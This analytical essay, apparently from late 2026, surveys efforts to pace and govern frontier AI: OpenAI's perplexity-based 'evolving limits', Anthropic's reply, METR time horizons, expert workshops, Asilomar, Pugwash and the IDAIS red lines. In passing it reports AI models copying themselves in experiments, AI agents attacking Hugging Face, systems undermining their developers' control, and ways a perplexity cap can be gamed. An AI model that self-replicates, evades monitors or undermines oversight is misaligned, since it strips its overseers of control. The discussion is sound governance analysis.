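Checking compliance can depend on employees speaking up, and companies can make that expensive. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them. Since January 2026, a California law has forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. The European Union's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

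Employees can be mistaken, and one person rarely sees the whole project, so a report is better treated as a reason to inspect than as proof of cheating. Employees who report would also be better protected in some countries than in others. When the chemist Vil Mirzayanov wrote in 1992 that Russia had secretly developed new nerve agents, the authorities arrested him and put him on trial, though they later dropped the case. A treaty could oblige every government to protect people who contact inspectors, but an engineer in Beijing would take a much bigger risk by relying on that promise than one in San Francisco.

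### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

Inspectors also need something to compare with the limit. If companies agree to pace AI development, they have to decide what they are pacing.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Downes (2026), they want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They present the limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. The limits could loosen as safety methods get better and people become more capable.

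Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later supply the missing details, but for now a developer could endorse both principles without changing its plans.

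They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's own figures on 22 November.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers score it using the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Suppose the pieces are words, and the model gives the four correct words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the inverse of the product, 64, and then its fourth root because there are four words, which gives about 2.83.

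A perplexity of 2.83 means the model did as well, on average, as one that gave each correct word a probability of 1 in 2.83. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.04, and call it the loss. A limit based on perplexity would set a minimum score that no model could go below until its developer had shown adequate safeguards.

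A model's perplexity depends on how it divides up the text. If another model splits the same sentence into eight pieces and gives the whole sentence the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is the eighth root of 64, or about 1.68, which is a much better score even though the model predicts the sentence no better. The explainer *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces, but every company would have to do so on the same text.

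Perplexity also rewards confidence, not only accuracy. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of 0.51, the correct word is always its top choice, and its perplexity is 1.96. Another model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten, but on the tenth gives it 0.05 and gives a wrong word a higher probability. It makes more mistakes, yet its perplexity is only 1.48. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a common kind of language model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong while still scoring a very low perplexity.

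Despite these problems, perplexity has followed real progress well enough to be interesting. Pachocki published scores for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to about 14%.

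The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, since newer models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on a small set of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same in the same data, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

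### Kaplan's reply

Models can improve this much at the same perplexity because developers train them in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for doing tasks well, such as solving problems or writing code, and perplexity doesn't measure that improvement.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and capping it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

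Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The following figures are from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
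| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Capability also varied, though less, among three versions of Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

The cap might also make AI less safe in ways that no score measures. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. They might then jump ahead when the limit rose.

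Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with a plausible range from a quarter to two-thirds. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which is some evidence against Ord's worry.

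Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the closed frontier, especially if a cap made developers put all their effort into the other stage. He also gives a contrived example of how to defeat the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives some correct answers a probability of zero. Halving the pace would still be a large effect from capping one number. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computation because it accounts for developers learning to train more efficiently, and McCandlish's disclosure supports that.

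Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Three measures are harder to game than one, but each needs its own limit, and the companies could disagree about all of them.

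The exchange also eased the secrecy problem a little. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted parts of METR's November report contained similar figures for Anthropic. If he was right, Anthropic had treated them as too sensitive to publish until a rival published its own.

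### Time horizons

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its researchers give people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A minister can understand this measure more easily than a technical one such as perplexity.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models' time horizons had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If a speed limit lengthened the doubling time to 7.2 months, they would grow about threefold.

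Enforcing such a limit would be difficult because the measurements are so rough. In March, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the limit had been 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. The available tasks had become too easy for the model, and METR had estimated rather than timed how long people would need for many of the longest ones. It has since added longer tasks, but better models will probably outgrow those too, and every change of tasks makes new scores harder to compare with an old limit.

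A long time horizon on coding doesn't mean that a model has good judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work that a computer can mark is the easiest to train models on and the easiest to test. But recursive self-improvement also depends heavily on choosing which research to pursue, so a limit based on coding tasks could be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

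Measures of the pace itself also differ. Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both show an acceleration, but only the first would violate a treaty that capped the speedup at 50%.

All of these tests come late if they cover only public models. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Kaplan's post includes an internal Anthropic model with a capability score of 186.3, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has 179.4. Lifland compares the gap to the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Outsiders can't test the internal model because Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models.

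A waiting period avoids some of these problems. An embedded evaluator could check Anthropic's 14-day wait using only the dates when training finished and when the model began research. The evaluator would still need a definition of when training is finished, which is less clear if a company keeps adjusting its models. The companies would also have to agree on which models are capable enough for the wait to apply.

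## How expert workshops study the problem

The companies arguing in late 2026 over what to limit faced a question that had come up at a Foresight Institute workshop in 2017. Participants there discussed sorting AI systems into permitted levels and perhaps barring systems that improve themselves. They noted that hardware would be relatively easy to monitor, but much of the software would not. Duettmann and colleagues quote this discussion in their report on the 2018 meeting, which also mentions a global leadership council on AI safety, an idea they credit to Sam Altman and others.

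Workshop participants had some of today's ideas nine years ago, but it is much harder to show that the workshops changed what anyone did.

### From guest list to report

Foresight, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote beneficial new technologies, held a strategy meeting on AGI every year from 2017 to 2019. Past participants helped set the agenda. In a survey at the 2017 meeting, 72% of respondents chose coordination, especially between the great powers, as the topic for 2018.

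The 2018 report lists 51 participants. Six worked for OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain (then a separate Google laboratory), and six more worked for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Others specialised in computer security, economics, the Chinese military or cryptocurrency. Nobody on the list represented a government or an army. Only one person came from a Chinese institution, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

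Ten participants wrote the report, none of them from those three developers. They recorded no votes. They mention "general skepticism" about persuading governments to use less military AI, and some doubts about blockchain, but they don't say who had these doubts or whether the two people from OpenAI agreed with the advice to companies. The recommendations are therefore ideas that came up at the meeting, and nobody who attended was committed to them.

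The analysis has three parts. The first covers theory and history, and compares a race to AGI with the nuclear and space races. The authors expected AGI to be harder to manage than either. A nuclear attack is rarely attractive in itself, whereas a developer can expect to profit from AI even without rivals. Satellites can also spot a missile site more easily than they can tell a dangerous AI project from a harmless one. The second part covers governments, using China and the United States as a test case, and private companies. The third covers cybersecurity and blockchain.

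Frontier training has become enormously expensive, although cheaper copies follow within months. The authors had thought AI was becoming so cheap and widely accessible that even small groups might conceivably build AGI. Their forecast for American policy was more accurate. They expected Congress, the courts and the White House largely to ignore AGI, leaving policy to depend on existing doctrine and the personal priorities of individual executive branch leaders. Congress has still not passed a law on the pace of AI, and the accord of September 2026 was the president's personal project.

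Including security specialists also proved worthwhile. The report quotes a warning from the 2017 meeting that attackers would one day, probably before AGI, have software that could discover unknown flaws while in contact with its target. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in 2026 came close to this, though they started from published fixes.

### What the 2018 meeting recommended

The best-known recommendation was to start with concrete, low-stakes problems. China was testing self-driving cars in special zones and, by one estimate, would face the hard questions about liability and safety about five years before the United States. The two countries could discuss these manageable questions first, then use the contacts and precedents to address more dangerous problems later.

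The report contains a good objection to its own advice: people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but nobody knows whether they still do when the stakes are high and there is no chance to learn from mistakes. Suppose two developers each value their working relationship at 10. Neither would break a promise about self-driving cars to gain 1, but either might break a promise about superintelligence to gain 100, so years of kept promises about cars would not show whether they would keep one about superintelligence. Low-stakes cooperation is more useful in a stag hunt, where each side mainly needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

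The second recommendation was to build a lasting community of experts and decision-makers who trust one another and can coordinate quickly in a crisis. The reasoning was that individuals have more freedom to act than government agencies. Respected researchers could refuse to work for a reckless company, for example, and others might follow. Another hope was that such meetings would reduce the unilateralist's curse among AI safety groups.

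The report also raises the possibility of turning a race in capabilities into a race in security, predictability and control. It lists this as a subject for further research rather than a recommendation, which seems right, because a developer can enter both races at once. Competition over security slows AI development only if developers would rather win that race than the capabilities race. Amodei's "race to the top" is a similar idea with the same difficulty.

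### Who was missing

The report acknowledges that its authors' generally Western backgrounds limit it. For example, "AI safety" might sound in China like an obstacle to efficiency, and a Chinese company's public pledge might carry less weight than a signal from political leaders. The second example weakens the report's recommendation that companies show their willingness to cooperate through public statements.

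Even with the bias acknowledged, the Western participants were guessing how Chinese officials would react, and no Chinese official was there to correct them. In 2023, a member of the OECD's expert group made a related complaint that poorer countries have very different needs in governing AI.

People who accept an invitation to a workshop on AGI tend to think that AGI matters. Someone who shares Jensen Huang's view of the danger has little reason to attend, so agreement among participants that a race would be dangerous is weak evidence that it would be. The workshop also lacked chief executives, who could have explained what would stop them from following its advice.

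Hosts and sponsors can also influence what a workshop studies. The 2018 report has a section on blockchain but none on the supply of AI chips. The blockchain section recommends approaching sympathetic people in the cryptocurrency community, and the report names Foresight among the nonprofits that accept cryptocurrency donations. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) lists four sponsors of a later workshop, including the Filecoin Foundation and the smart-contract company Agoric, both of which also supplied speakers. Cryptography is useful for checking AI agreements, so the subject may have deserved the time, but a workshop with different sponsors might have given more time to other subjects.

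The problem of selection is especially clear in small panels. *Global AI Governance* (Zhong, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a session at the UN Science Summit with three experts, one each from law, a non-governmental organisation and the study of how people use computers. Each spoke for 20 minutes, then they talked together for 30. Two researchers sorted the talks into 40 themes, reduced these to four principles, and built a five-phase framework for governing AI worldwide.

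The researchers defend the sample as the minimum necessary diversity, but a different lawyer might have produced different themes. They did better than most workshops in publishing the transcript and their coding, so anyone who doubts the principles can check what the experts said.

### The meetings of 2019 and 2024

Foresight's next meeting took place in San Francisco on 20 June 2019. About a third of the 53 listed participants had been on the previous year's list, which helps build trust but limits exposure to new opinions. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule. In six of the 13 sessions, a chair also wrote the summary. In one of those six, the three chairs presented a draft of their own book, so the summary is unlikely to report any objections to the book.

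The 2019 meeting focused on practical next steps. Brian Tse, a researcher at Oxford, led a session that took up the 2018 advice about low stakes. According to Duettmann and colleagues, he proposed that Chinese and foreign developers work together on accidents, misuse, racing and sharing benefits, through partnerships between laboratories, industry groups and networks of experts. He found that Chinese and international groups had no mechanism yet for reducing AI risks together, and that few organisations in China worked on the problem full time.

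Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reported on more than two dozen project ideas from a conference in Puerto Rico that January. Three were fairly advanced: a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a platform for forecasting technology, and a legal promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. At least a dozen others lacked a clear leader or an institution to run them. The institute had a list of over 1,000 possible volunteers, and money was less scarce than in many other nonprofit fields. Aguirre concluded that the main shortage was of capable project leaders, in which case another workshop to generate ideas would not have helped much.

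By 2024 Foresight had changed its approach. About sixty people met in San Francisco for two days in May, heard short talks, then split into seven working groups, each of which proposed a project. Foresight had been giving grants for AI safety for nearly a year and encouraged participants to apply. The recommendations in the 2018 report were mostly for governments and companies, whereas the workshop participants could do some of the work themselves.

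The subject had also changed. Most of the groups worked on technical tools, such as cryptography, cyber defence and ways to test a model without revealing its secrets. One group wanted to add language models as players in war games about a race to AGI. A group of five did most of the work on relations between states and proposed three levels of control. The riskiest models would run only in a shared international facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. An international body would monitor models of medium risk, and national governments would handle the rest. The group had not worked out who would pay for the facility or how to govern military AI.

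Foresight's 2024 report printed the summary of somebody else's talk on deepfakes under the title of Richard Ngo's talk. Ngo, then at OpenAI, spoke about the aims of alignment when many AI systems interact, but readers can't learn from the report what he said. Summaries are often the only public record of a workshop, and a mistake this obvious suggests that nobody asked the speakers to check theirs.

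### Role-plays and surveys

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference studied disagreement differently, by surveying participants and holding panels on the questions that divided them most, including whether anyone should build superintelligence and who should control it. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) describes five days of meetings, with a small workshop followed by a larger conference. The speakers included researchers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese company Tencent. On the last day everyone voted on which actions to prioritise.

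The workshop also included a role-play in which participants considered, for instance, what advice to give "Bob", the leader of a company trying to build AGI. Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary* reports that participants felt they had too few tools even when they "held a position of seemingly great power". Poor coordination between sectors, or even within one group, made it harder to act decisively. Participants felt more able to act once they had ways to monitor events and communicate. They also found that global powers had reasons to cooperate, to gain the benefits of AI and to prevent a catastrophe.

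A role-play can reveal problems that a discussion misses, because players have to make decisions and deal with the consequences. But the results depend on what options the designers give the players. If the rules give Bob, an executive, no regulator to call, his player will feel short of options, which tells us little about real executives. The programme set aside only an hour for the scenario groups.

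A real case came close to the same result. Helen Toner spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, and Tasha McCauley helped chair a session at Foresight's meeting that June. In November 2023 both held one of the most powerful positions in AI, a seat on OpenAI's board, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board members could not enforce their decision. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

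The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures relied more on surveys. Its staff drew up a list of possible risks, benefits and solutions from research and earlier discussions, and members commented on a draft. The final questionnaire had 131 items. Members scored each from 0 to 10 for importance and again for "actionability", meaning how much governments could do about it.

The staff also calculated the variance, which measures how far apart the scores were. If ten members all give a risk 6 for importance, the average is 6 and the variance is 0. If five give it 10 and five give it 2, the average is still 6 but the variance is 16. On the OECD's scale, half of the second group thinks the risk is the most important issue facing governments and the other half thinks it is marginal. The 2018 Foresight report had no way to show such a split.

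The survey is less helpful on races. The OECD told members to score actionability "assuming that political will exists", and to consider what a group of like-minded countries could achieve. In a race between the United States and China, political will is missing and the countries are not like-minded. A high score would mean only that governments could fix the problem after dealing with its hardest part.

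To build scenarios, the staff then took the most important fifth of the items and kept only those in the top half for actionability. This is a weakness in a method meant to prepare for the future, because an urgent problem would drop out if members thought it was very hard to solve. The undesirable futures did still include competition leading to a race to the bottom on safety. Some members also warned that people give higher scores to subjects they already know.

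OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) lists ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. OECD staff drafted its conclusions, members commented on them, and government delegates reviewed them before publication. The risks include competitive race dynamics, and the policy priorities include reducing them. OECD's *AI's potential futures* suggests doing this through global safety standards that governments develop together. The government review gives the report more official weight than Foresight's, but it also means that the people criticised for racing could soften the criticism.

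The group had grown to more than 65 members, and some found it hard to contribute properly at meetings. According to OECD notes, one member suggested surveying more academics and civil society groups, because governments already consult companies regularly.

Anonymous surveys can reduce the influence of powerful members. In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also collected answers anonymously for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, partly because some panellists might work for organisations with a stake in AI policy. Their experts gave all 24 risks in the study more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with pragmatic precautions. Anonymity helps if one person is exaggerating to protect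 an employer, but not if the organisers have mostly chosen people who worry about AI.

### What happened afterwards

The Foresight reports made dozens of suggestions, and some of them came true in one form or another.

| Suggestion | What happened |
|---|---|
| Begin Chinese–foreign cooperation where stakes are low (2018) | Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group of companies and nonprofits, in 2018 and left in 2020 |
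| Present AI safety research as security research (2018) | Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 |
| Adopt seL4, an operating-system core with mathematical proofs of its security (2018) | Most computers still use conventional systems |
| Have researchers describe the possible harms of their work (2019) | NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required this in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021 |
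| Set up an initiative for Chinese–foreign work on AI risk (2019) | Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing in 2020 |

The dates alone don't show that the workshops were responsible. Other computer scientists had already proposed statements about harm in 2018, and the British government renamed its institute to emphasise crime and national security. Participants in the 2019 session had also worried that discussing risks could become a "box-ticking exercise", so the checklist may not have surprised them.

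Concordia is the best example of a proposal with lasting results. It later worked with the Shanghai AI Lab on the lab's testing rules. But Tse was already writing a report on cooperation with Chinese developers when he came to the 2019 meeting, so he might well have founded Concordia anyway. The meeting may have helped him find colleagues or refine the plan.

The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* says that three of its workshops, each with 20 to 25 participants, played "a seminal role" in creating a worldwide network on AI safety and ethics. Organisers may overstate their own influence, and the effect of these workshops is hard to isolate because many groups were holding similar meetings in those years and the same people went to several of them.

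Several of the 2018 participants later took senior positions at AI companies or in government. Tom Brown, who was at Google Brain in 2018, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and his colleague Catherine Olsson later joined it. Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung of the Future of Humanity Institute became the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and then the prime minister's adviser on AI. Jim O'Neill, an investor, became the US deputy health secretary in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI* (2019) lists Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, among the participants in Puerto Rico.

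This shows that the organisers were good at spotting people who would become influential, but not that the meetings made them influential or changed how they behaved once they were. To find that out, someone would have to compare them with similar people who were invited but couldn't come. Brown also helped start another frontier developer, which is awkward for a meeting about avoiding a race. Anthropic's founders would answer that a careful competitor makes the race safer.

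There is also no public case of the 2018 network coordinating quickly in a crisis, as its planners wanted. When the company leaders endorsed pacing on 12 September 2026, they did so in public posts, and none of them had been on the 2018 guest list. Old friendships may have helped privately. The Future of Humanity Institute, which sent as many people in 2018 as the three big developers combined, closed in 2024.

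A workshop can lead to more work even when its participants find no answer. Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the lack of a plausible plan for life after AGI was a reason to gather people from different disciplines, and he arranged another workshop for December 2025.

### Two conferences at Asilomar

A conference can sometimes set rules that a whole field follows. The moratorium on recombinant DNA began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers, journalists and physicians, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

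They sorted experiments by risk and matched each type to precautions. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed rules. A university that broke them could lose its funding.

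In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same place. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a list of principles. Participants discussed and revised the list, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that self-improving AI should be strictly controlled. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed the principles.

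Nearly ten years later, both men were still running companies in the race that the principles were supposed to prevent. The principles don't specify which precautions count as strict, who should check them or what happens to a developer that ignores them. The 90% rule made such vagueness likely because any eleven people in a group of a hundred could block a proposal. A proposal that would have burdened the developers had little chance if their employees opposed it.

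Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, complained within weeks that the two principles on transparency were "much too narrow". One covers why an AI system caused harm, and the other covers its use in court decisions. He wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. A principle requiring this would have been much more useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down, but much harder to get 90% of attendees to agree to.

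The biologists had several advantages. They had already stopped some of their experiments and needed an agreement to resume them, whereas the AI researchers in 2017 would have continued their work without one. The biologists were also regulating particular experiments that they did themselves, which made it easier to write exact rules. There was little money at stake yet. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year after the conference.

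Above all, the NIH could punish scientists who broke the rules, which corresponds to the fine in the earlier games. The leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so no single funder has that power over them. A government could gain similar power by requiring a licence for large training runs, and a few chip suppliers could refuse to sell to a developer, but neither had agreed to do so in 2017.

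The NIH also began relaxing the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. AI companies might accept a limit more readily if they expected it to loosen in the same way, which is roughly what OpenAI proposes with its evolving limits.

The 1975 conference had its own gaps. Most of the participants were the scientists whose work was under discussion, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding the weapons programme that Pasechnik later revealed. The NIH had no grants in the Soviet Union that it could withdraw.

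## Scientists' dialogues across borders and joint assessments

Scientists from rival countries can help their governments in two ways, even though they can't bind them. First, they can raise ideas that officials can't yet voice. If an American official suggests capping AI self-improvement, Beijing may treat the suggestion as an offer, and opponents at home may call it a surrender. A professor can make the same suggestion over dinner, see how the other side reacts, and drop it if the reaction is bad. Second, scientists can write a shared account of the facts, so that negotiators don't have to argue about whether a danger exists before they discuss what to do about it.

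### What Pugwash achieved

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned in a manifesto that hydrogen bombs could end human life, and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Two years later 22 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came from both sides of the Cold War and spoke as individuals. The Soviet participants needed their government's approval to travel, which made them less independent but more useful, because they could take ideas back to people in power.

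In 1962 the Pugwash conferences took up a dispute that had stalled official talks on banning nuclear tests. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check for secret underground explosions, and the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, which would need far fewer visits. That December Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators first asked for eight to ten inspections and came down to seven in early 1963, but the Soviets would not go above three. Unable to agree on a ban on all tests, the two sides signed a treaty in 1963 that left out underground tests and banned only the kinds each country could detect from outside.

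Agreement on missile defence took longer. Soviet officials saw nothing wrong with shooting down incoming missiles. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would push the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier still rejected this argument in 1967, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

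The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits contacts like these with helping to change Soviet policy on both subjects. He also notes a difference between the Soviet and American systems that may matter for China. Outsiders found it hard to reach the Soviet leadership, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. In the United States, ideas reached officials easily but then had to get past Congress and the military.

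Pugwash's contribution to the 1963 treaty is uncertain, because official negotiations were under way at the same time, and the Cuban missile crisis and public anger over fallout also pushed governments toward an agreement. Pugwash scientists also helped lay the groundwork for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union later violated it on an enormous scale, which shows that even good dialogue between scientists can lead to an agreement that one side has no intention of keeping.

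### Four statements on AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists from China and the West meet. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, the first in Oxford in 2023 and the fourth in Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University dean and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the first three IDAIS statements. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the same award and a Nobel Prize, signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

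The Oxford group mainly asked governments to register the most capable models and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It also asked governments to define red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but it did not specify what those lines should be.

The Beijing group supplied five in March 2024. No AI system, they wrote, should be able to do any of the following:

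1. Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
4. Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

These lines are much more specific than the Asilomar principles of 2017, but developers may already have crossed some of them. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, given suitable tools and told to replicate, made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Whether this counts is debatable, because the models were following instructions, and copying files on a computer that the researchers controlled is much easier than escaping from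 a company. It is also unclear whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed the fourth line, since they acted on their own but did little damage. A government that wanted to ignore either event could use the wording to justify doing so, and neither event triggered a penalty, because nobody had agreed to impose one.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to the question of who would enforce the limits. They called on states to set up AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and pay for independent research on verification (summarised in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)*, 2024). Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set out at the Beijing meeting. The text, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests that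 countries could enforce common standards by denying market access to developers who don't meet them.

Under this plan, neither China nor the United States would send inspectors into the other's laboratories. But each government would have to trust the other's regulator, which might be lenient toward a national champion. The scientists wanted research on verification partly for this reason. They expected that states would eventually need to check one another's claims, and the methods for doing so did not exist yet.

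By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists had more evidence. They warned that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' control, and they asked governments for red lines that one state could verify in another. Less than two years earlier, the group had been asking for more safety research. None of the four statements proposed a general limit on the pace of AI progress, although the first Beijing red line, read strictly, would slow recursive self-improvement.

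### Did officials take up any of it?

Governments have also heard from participants in Track 2 dialogues, who usually say little in public. In 2020, however, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general who then ran the Brookings Institution in Washington, published paired accounts of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Their groups had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much control people should keep over such weapons. The groups later produced a joint glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva the previous year.

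The best candidate for a Track 2 success is the 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It closely matches what the Brookings and Tsinghua groups had discussed. But the American, British and French governments had made the same promise about their own weapons in 2022, so the idea had also reached officials by other routes. At most, the dialogue probably helped Chinese officials get used to the idea.

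Parts of the IDAIS programme have also appeared in practice. The Shanghai AI Lab's testing framework, published in 2025, uses red lines for risks the lab considers intolerable. In September 2026, two years after the Venice scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, the United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, though the attack on Hugging Face and the long history of nuclear hotlines may have influenced them more than the scientists did. The proposals that demanded more of developers have made less progress. No government has required developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and nobody denies market access to countries that tolerate dangerous models.

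IDAIS has one of the advantages that Evangelista describes, because some of its Chinese members are close to the country's leaders. In June 2024, Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work. But the most famous Western signatories, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, don't run AI companies, and in the United States companies decide how fast to train models.

### Three assessments of the evidence

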